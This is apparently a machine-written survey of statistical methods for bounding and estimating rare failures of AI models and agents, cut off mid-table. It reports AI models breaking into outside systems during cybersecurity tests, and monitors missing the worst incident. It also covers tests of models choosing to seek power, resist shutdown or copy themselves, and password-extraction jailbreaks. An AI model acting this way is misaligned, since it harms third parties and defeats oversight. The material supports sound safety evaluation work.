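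They then worked backwards to find what someone would already have to believe for a short test to convince them. The program needed a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasted 1,000 hours. In one example, the person had to believe before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, so the person had nearly all of that confidence before it began.

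### Using the worst prior that fits

Few assessors could justify a complete prior, but they might be able to defend a more limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after it is updated on the data.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor is 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. If nobody has died, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. The favourable 90% sits exactly at the goal, the highest rate the statement allows. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, since much more dangerous cars would probably have killed someone during the test, whereas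 cars that only just miss the standard are the hardest to tell from good ones. After n clean miles, the confidence that the cars meet the standard is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Here ε is the goal, θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the cars meet it, and q is the human rate. If θ is 90%, the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If θ is 10%, they must drive 476 million.

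A single failure greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. To show a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the 90% assessor would need about 190 million miles if there had been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there had been one. With a flat prior, one death raises the requirement only from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion.

The reason is that one death changes which prior is the worst. The new worst prior puts the favourable 90% of belief at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10^15 miles. A death is so unlikely at that rate that observing one eliminates almost all of the favourable belief. The requirement of 3.9 billion miles therefore depends on this lower limit, which is hard to determine. Setting it at one death in 10^12 miles would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

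Conservative inference also cannot support a claim stricter than the assessor's goal, no matter how many clean miles there are. The worst prior depends on the question being asked. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it to answer a different question, such as what the expected death rate is, will give an answer that is too optimistic.

Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that an agent's chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million per run. Supporting a claim that the chance is below 1 in a million would then take about 830,000 runs without a catastrophe, instead of the 3 million needed without this prior. If the assessor were 50% confident at the start, it would take 3.3 million runs, so the prior would not reduce the testing needed.

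The case for the method therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by ordinary means. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a spending cap or permission limit simple enough to check completely. A developer's reputation is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if ten comparable products in a row had met their requirement, someone with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it too. Few developers have released ten comparable agents, and nobody has a good way to measure how comparable two agents are.

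A clean record can also justify extending operation in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that combines conservative inference with deployment in stages. The early stages limit the risk, and safe driving during them supports stronger predictions for the later ones. This is probably the most practical use of a clean record for AI agents too, although developers would have to reassess how much of the old record still applies to each new version of the model.

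### Failures that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that a catastrophe would appear in the record. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test setup is sound and whether the check for failures is reliable.

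Suppose someone notices each failure with probability d. The chance that a run produces a failure that someone notices is then p × d. A record with no noticed failures limits only this product to 3/n, so the bound on p becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If reviewers notice half of all failures, the company needs twice as many runs to support the same claim. If they notice only one in ten, three million runs with no noticed failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

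A company can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many its reviewers find. If they find all 20 of 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of failures, at 95% confidence. The estimate is valid only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and no number of runs can put a bound on how often it happens.

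Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an idea of how large d might be. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into outside systems. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything, so a record based on complaints might have shown no incidents.

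The review had missed a set of transcripts (records of what the model did in a run) that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

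If there were only four incidents, the original review found 75% of them. The larger search found all four, but a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what those four incidents looked like.

A reviewer that is also a model may make the same mistake as the agent and so miss the failures that mistake causes. When Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most serious incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

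### Why 481 million transcripts are not 481 million trials

The upper limit that the rule of three gives for the larger search depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic found nothing worse than the four known incidents. Counting every transcript in the search would put the chance of something worse below 1 in 160 million per transcript. Counting only the 9.2 million transcripts from the second stage would raise that limit to 1 in 3 million, and counting only the original 141,006 runs would raise it to 1 in 47,000. The highest limit is about 3,400 times the lowest, before any correction for incidents the search may have missed.

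Most of the 481 million transcripts could not have contained this kind of failure. In the four incidents, a model was told to attack a target and told that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. The larger search also covered training environments, many tests unrelated to security, and logs from *subagents*, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of its task. Adding a million transcripts of arithmetic exercises would lower the apparent rate of break-ins without making any security test safer. Even 9.2 million is too large a denominator, because a web address in a transcript doesn't show that the model could reach the site or that anyone had asked it to attack something.

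The transcripts are not independent either. An agent and its subagents can leave several transcripts of one piece of work, and training repeats the same tasks many times. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, and in four of the seven runs involved, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative inference to correlated runs by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure directly follows another failure. The earlier formula for correlated runs implies that any number of them provides at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent runs, so a correlation of only 0.001 between every pair would reduce 481 million transcripts to the equivalent of about 1,000. Real transcripts are instead correlated in clusters, and nobody has measured how strongly.

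The larger search is good evidence that few incidents of this kind had happened in the records it covered, which is what Anthropic and the victims most needed to know. To estimate the chance of another incident, Anthropic would have to count the separate occasions when a model had both a reason to attack and a way out, and that number may be quite small.

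## Forecasting the worst response among billions from a few thousand tests

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, but the public will then send it billions. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but the simulation cannot estimate the rate precisely when the behaviour is rare enough. Estimates based on counting failures always have this problem. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000.

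*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn more from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure and extrapolating from the closest ones.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

Because a model's responses to the same query vary, each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with p = 0.001 and p = 10^(−12) will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is far more dangerous, and a developer can often measure the difference without seeing a failure. The method has five steps:

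1. Estimate p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 1.
3. Rank the scores. The highest of m scores stands for the top 1/(m + 1) of all queries, the second highest for the top 2/(m + 1), and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log(fraction of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
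5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose the 1-in-1,000 query (only one query in 1,000 is riskier) has p = 0.000001, which gives ψ = −2.63. If the slope a is −10, ψ rises by 0.1 for each unit of log n. Going from 1,000 to a billion multiplies n by a million, so log n rises by 13.8 and ψ by 1.38, to −1.24. The 1-in-a-billion query then has p of about 0.03.

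| Number of queries | Forecast p of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 32 |

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. The last row would be about 1 in 1,000 if ψ rose by 0.05 for each unit of log n, and about 1 in 6 if it rose by 0.15.

The riskiest query in deployment can also exceed the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the chance that at least one of n independent queries has a risk above a level τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the fraction of queries at or below τ. When τ is the risk of the 1-in-n query, this chance is about 63%, so the riskiest query will exceed even a perfect forecast more often than not. The method needs the line because an F taken only from the test queries would give a chance of zero for any τ above the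 highest test score.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with p above a chosen level. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is fairly safe. If the line in the example described all queries, a billion of them would produce about 14 harmful responses, although the riskiest would have only about a 3% chance of producing one.

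The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to fit tails to recorded losses. The largest values of many distributions behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially, and the logarithm of an exponential tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues' *Gumbel-tail method* therefore assumes that the shape ξ is zero on the ψ scale instead of estimating it. This makes the forecast steadier but wrong if the tail has another shape. They expect a Gumbel by analogy with language models, whose error falls predictably as developers spend more on optimising them, because picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation.

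### Tests on harmful text and on multiple-choice decisions

Most of the experiments involve only text. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a model write 100,000 queries for each, all meant to get the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They mostly used 100 to 1,000 queries to make the forecast, then checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

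For most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so a single pass is enough to calculate p, however small it is. But p doesn't include the probability of any other wording of the same instructions.

The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores, which is the same as fitting a log-normal to −log p. Its fit mostly reflects ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

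| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentence: share of queries above a risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: riskiest instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of instructions that lead to a bad choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

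The Gumbel-tail method did better on every row, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10. The paper gives 72% across all sizes. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the Gumbel-tail method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

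A smaller experiment counted a response as a failure if it contained a key term from the instructions anywhere. Jones and colleagues had to estimate p by sampling 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where too few queries had produced a failure. They did this for 10,000 queries, which required at least a million responses. The forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. But 100 samples cannot measure probabilities far below 1%, and the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

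Only one set of experiments involved choices like those an agent makes. A model wrote about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question offered an acceptable action and a bad one, in which the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Here p was the probability that the model chose the bad action.

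The average error for the riskiest instructions was 0.05 on the probability itself, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no instructions in the test had made the bad action the likelier choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The model had no tools and took no action, and Jones and colleagues warn that its answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

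The researchers had to score the deployment queries to check the forecast, so their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase, and nobody has checked the line that far. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest p after release, which would at least show whether the line still fits.

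### Three reasons the line misses

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. If a positive error means that the forecast was too high, then

error = noise + curvature − missing kind + remainder

The noise comes from which queries happen to be in the test set. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the 1-in-1,001 query, but there is a 14% chance that its true frequency is above 1 in 500 and an 18% chance that it is below 1 in 5,000. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average, and the excess grows as the line extends further. In one example with a perfectly straight tail, a test of 44 queries gave forecasts that were, on average, right for a deployment 2.7 times as large as the real one. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues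 overestimated more often than they underestimated.

Curvature is the error from a tail that is not straight on the ψ scale. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the scores rise above the line, and too high if the tail is lighter.

The third part appears when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test missed. If one query in 100,000 uses an unusually effective jailbreak, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries will include about ten. If the test misses them, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

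The same error occurs when the population of users changes slightly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference, yet the risk of their most dangerous queries can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof replaces about two queries in each deployment with very dangerous ones. In a billion queries, those two have almost no effect on any average, but they determine the maximum risk. Even if a developer shows that test queries closely resemble real ones, the forecast may still be wrong.

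They also tested the forecast on real user prompts. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that each of eleven models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no trend by model size. The ratio was 246 for the largest Gemma and 5 for the second smallest.

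These results look worse than those of Jones and colleagues, who underestimated about a third of the time. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues had a single model write all the queries for each question from the same instructions, so their queries were probably more alike than real users' queries. The test sets of 44 were also very small, and an offensive first word is a poor measure of harm.

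The forecast can also be too high on real prompts. For a similar offensive-word score on one model, it was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and with 25,000, each time for a deployment ten times larger. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores approach a ceiling that the line continues past, though their checks did not confirm this. Because the error can go either way, a developer cannot fix the forecast by adding a standard safety margin.

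### Training models to have a forecastable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They make a forecast from the small set, measure its error on the large one, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

A model could also satisfy this goal by becoming uniformly dangerous, since that would make it predictable. When they trained without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score.

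The first main experiment was a password game in which the system prompt gave a small Qwen3 model a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Each query was an attempt to extract the password. About 0.3% of the queries contained an optimised attack, so a test set of 44 queries usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training used 33 passwords, and the final measurements used seven others.

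The forecasts' average squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell from 3.08 to 0.07, so a typical miss shrank from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. Across training runs, the squared error fell about 60-fold on average, compared with less than sixfold for ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores. Both methods made the worst leak about 10^40 times less likely.

The second experiment used a very simple agent, a small neural network that moves through an eight-by-eight grid towards a goal and must avoid traps, which appear in only about 0.15% of layouts. Its risk score is *regret*, the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Training for forecastability reduced the forecasts' squared error 14-fold, but training the agent only to earn more reward reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only when the researchers also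 corrected each forecast for the errors seen in training, which brought the reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for reward training.

The researchers measured these reductions in squared error under conditions they designed to make the original forecast fail. The training inputs also contained the rare kinds of input that the small test sets missed. The method can therefore teach a model to behave predictably on dangerous inputs that a developer already has, but there is no evidence that it works for kinds that nobody has collected. It also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of training inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests.

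Results on real prompts were weaker. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, squared error fell by a factor of more than 300 on average for one model size, but the trained models that the researchers checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts. Most replies were strings of asterisks. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the risk scores can move, kept the model working and reduced squared error by a factor of 3.2.

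The failed runs illustrate the wider danger that training a model on a risk score may improve the score without making the model safer, for example if the model leaks the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none, but ordinary safety training also brought the number to zero. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method works on the much larger models behind commercial agents.

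### What agents add

To measure p for an agent, the developer has to run the task many times and count the failures. Calculating the probability directly from the model takes the least compute, but that works for one fixed sentence. An agent can delete a database through countless different sequences of commands, and each result depends on how the computer responds.

Estimating a failure probability p of 1 in 1,000 from about ten failures takes 10,000 runs of the same task. Doing this for 1,000 tasks takes 10 million runs, which at ten minutes each would occupy 1,000 copies of the agent for ten weeks. The fit uses only the ten highest scores, so the developer could stop early on tasks that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Reweighted sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this, could also reduce the number of runs per task.

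Too few runs per task would bias the forecast as well as make it noisier. If 1,000 tasks all had a p of exactly 1% and each were run 100 times, three or four would fail five times or more by chance, and the highest estimate would probably be 5% or 6%. The ten highest scores would seem to form a rising tail, and extending the line through them would lead to a forecast of even riskier tasks that do not exist. Tasks with no failures would also get no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

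Schwarzer and Niekum encountered this noise in the gridworld when they replaced exact scores with sampled ones. Sampling identified only about 16% of the riskiest layouts with one attempt per layout, and 68% with 32 attempts. Training on sampled scores still improved the forecast, but with one attempt per layout, the agent's average reward on ordinary tasks fell from about 0.76 to 0.16.

The method also assumes that p stays the same however many queries people send. If agents can share discoveries, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, p can rise with the number of agents, so the forecast may be too low.

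An agent's failures also differ in size, and p measures only how likely they are. Suppose one task has a 10% chance of a $20 mistake and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss. Ranking them by p puts the first task on top, even though its expected loss is $2 and the second's is $1,000.

One solution is to count only losses above a threshold s. Each task then has its own probability p(s) of costing more than s, and the average of p(s) over all tasks is the exceedance probability P(S > s), one point on the severity curve. The developer could repeat the fit at $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million to get more points. Higher thresholds require more runs because fewer failures exceed them.

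The other solution is to score each task by its expected loss, as in the gridworld, where the score is regret. The score should probably be the logarithm of the loss, because a Pareto tail in dollars becomes a straight line on that scale. But the expected loss of a task may depend almost entirely on an outcome that a thousand runs never produce. In the gridworld, the researchers avoid this problem by calculating regret exactly, which is impossible for an agent working on a company's servers.

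To forecast losses with this method, a developer would need a sample of tasks that includes the rare kinds found in real work. The test environment would have to let an agent complete a harmful action without hurting anyone, and the developer would need a realistic estimate of the monetary cost of the result. The developer would also need enough runs to estimate p(s) at each threshold. The forecast would need a range of uncertainty, which Jones and colleagues do not provide.

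Checking the forecast would take the most computation. Jones and colleagues could check theirs against up to 90,000 further queries because scoring each query took one pass through the model. At 10,000 runs per task, the same check on 90,000 agent tasks would take 900 million runs. A developer could probably do this only for short tasks and for losses small enough to occur often.

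## Sampling rare failures on purpose and correcting for it

Estimating the probability of a rare failure by counting takes many runs because almost none of them fail. If a failure has probability p and a developer counts failures in n runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however small p is. If p is one in a million, 100 failures take about 100 million runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, 1,000 copies of an agent working in parallel would need almost two years.

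Statisticians have two standard ways to get similar accuracy from far fewer runs. One is reweighted sampling, and the other is to break a very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

### Reweighting runs from a more reckless agent

*Importance sampling* takes its runs from a modified agent that fails often, and counts each failure as only a fraction of one. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces run x, and q(x) the probability that the modified agent produces it. Let f(x) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from N runs of the modified agent is

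estimate = (1/N) × sum of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the N runs

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of the run. The estimate is right on average, or *unbiased*, because the modified agent produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight:

sum over all x of q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = sum over all x of p(x) × f(x) = P(failure)

This requires q(x) to be above zero for every failure that the original agent could produce.

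A developer can calculate the weights without knowing the failure rate, because the probability of a given output is the product of the model's probabilities for each of its tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody can calculate the failure rate directly this way, because that would require listing every output that counts as a failure and adding up the probabilities.

Suppose an agent can delete a database with either of two commands. The original agent uses the first in 80 runs per million and the second in 20, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The modified agent uses each command in 10% of runs.

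| Command | p | q | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 modified runs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 100 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.02 |

The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 0.0001, the correct rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the error:

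(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of modified runs that fail, and D measures how uneven the weights of the failures are. D is zero if the modified agent makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is 0.36, so the relative error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need 1.7 million runs to reach the same error.

### Dividing an unlikely event into stages

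*Splitting* uses the original agent. The developer chooses intermediate events on the way to the failure, estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before, and multiplies:

P(failure) = P(E₁) × P(E₂, given E₁) × … × P(failure, given the last event)

If the failure is an agent deleting a database and its backup, the intermediate events might include finding a password and logging in to the main server. The developer makes 1,000 runs and saves the state of the computer in each run that reaches the first event. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states, and the process repeats for each later event. If a tenth of the runs at each of six stages reach the next event, the 6,000 runs give an estimated probability of one in a million.

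Each stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Six stages add 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. The real error is larger than 23% because this calculation assumes that the runs in a stage are independent, while about ten runs start from each saved state and share whatever is unusual about it.

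*Subset simulation* is a version of splitting that defines the stages by a score. It keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the samples, makes variations of them that score at least as high as the lowest one kept, and repeats until the score reaches the failure level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations and needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The prompts were random strings of tokens, and according to the paper, the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

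*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to half-written answers. It uses internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) to decide which ones get more samples.

Answer length is a convenient score because it rises gradually towards the failure level. Many severe failures have no obvious score like this. For example, an agent that deletes a database with its first command doesn't pass through any intermediate stages.

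### Early tests on single tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that doesn't require any observed failures. The task was to estimate how often a small model would output a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the only randomness came from the input, a string of independently sampled tokens.

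The experiments used eight kinds of input, each with 256 target tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 passes through the model, so plain sampling would usually have missed the target token. A much larger plain sample provided the true probabilities.

The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the target token. The better of two versions splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million artificial samples.

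Both importance sampling methods did better than both versions of activation extrapolation. The simpler version of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the study, gives an example in which importance sampling fails. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. An agent that misbehaves only on a trigger nobody can find would pose a similar problem.

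ARC also acknowledges that single tokens are an unrealistic test, because a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still studies single tokens but applies splitting to the activations.

### Estimates for whole answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of whole answers. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For importance sampling, they built the modified model by adding to the activations a vector that makes the model less likely to refuse.

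Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a copy that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often blends with a large share of the copy comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. Because the method extrapolates, it doesn't use importance weights.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrite the end of an answer. They accept or reject each rewrite by a rule that makes extreme answers more common, then correct for the rule's effect. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation with a score based on how close a model's activations are to those from known failures.

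| Source | What they estimated | Ground truth | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to each request, for five models | 10,000 plain samples per request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Which requests Qwen 3 4B sometimes grants after refusing 100 times | 100,000 plain samples per request | Up to 30 times fewer samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | How often a tiny story-writing model produces hard-to-read or very improbable text | Plain samples, which do not reach the most extreme text | None for events below about 1 in 100,000 in a test by Yang and colleagues, where it found no cases |
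| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Chance of misreading a handwritten digit, and of a successful jailbreak | Plain samples for digits, less certain reference values for jailbreaks | Error 400 to 500 times smaller than ordinary subset simulation, for digits |

These savings aren't comparable. Pernice and Aranguri measured how well their method separates requests that the model sometimes grants from those it never granted in 100,000 tries. A method can do this well and still get the rates wrong. SCARCE reports an average error of 2.6% on jailbreaks, but its reference values were uncertain by about 28%, too much to confirm that accuracy. SCARCE's method also needs labelled examples of failures, which a developer may not have for a failure that has never happened.

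Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, their reference sample would contain only one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. They also excluded requests with no failures in the reference sample from the comparison, so the test is weakest for the rarest failures.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, they estimated a 28% chance. To estimate the risk in deployment, a developer would still need to extrapolate from the queries tested to others.

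### Training a model to fail

The strongest evidence for very rare events comes from Yang and colleagues. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to fail more often. Training rewards the copy more the closer it gets to the failure and penalizes it for departing from the original model. The penalty increases when the weights become too uneven. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, their method does not require examples of the failure.

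The score only has to reward something the failure requires. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward any delete command. Runs that delete data without the extra permissions waste samples but do not bias the estimate. Leaving one way of failing out of the score is more dangerous, because training may make that kind of failure even rarer.

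Most of the 319 test events were simply the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in an output, so estimates of their probability could be checked very precisely. At each step of an ordinary output, the model calculates the chance that the chosen token comes next. Adding these chances until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears. For the rarest of these events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the reference values calculated this way had a standard error of about 1%.

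For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained copy needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million, roughly 84,000 times as many. With training included, plain sampling would still have taken about 950 times as much computation. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 400, training the copy took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling.

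The method had less of an advantage over plain sampling when the event could happen in more ways. For three words in a fixed order, with a probability of about 1 in 170,000, it needed 1,020 times fewer samples. For three words in any of the six possible orders, with a probability of about 1 in 270,000, it needed 196 times fewer. An agent can usually cause a given loss in far more than six ways, so this advantage may not carry over to agents.

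### Reversing the safety training

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model trained to avoid a particular failure. In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret values. An ordinary comparison can leak information through its running time, so the safe version takes the same time whatever the values are.

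ALE compares the model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverses the change and continues in that direction until failures are common. It sets how far to go by scanning unlabelled outputs. In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs contained the failure.

The researchers made two estimates from this batch. The first used importance sampling. The second used the token probabilities of the failed outputs to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate was changing, then extended a straight line back to the safer model. It doesn't need the batch to contain every kind of failure, but it assumes that rate of change is constant.

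The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Each direct count included at least five failures. Each batch had 1,024 labelled outputs, in addition to the scan, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. This accuracy is useful to a developer who wants to know whether safety training reduced a failure's rate tenfold or a thousandfold.

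### When the sample misses a route to disaster

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a small reported error. Suppose an agent can destroy a backup through the command line or through a cloud provider's website, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, for a total of 1 in a million. A developer builds a modified agent that destroys the backup through the command line in 20% of runs but is no more likely than the original to do so through the website.

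| Route | Original agent | Modified agent | Failures in 10,000 modified runs | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
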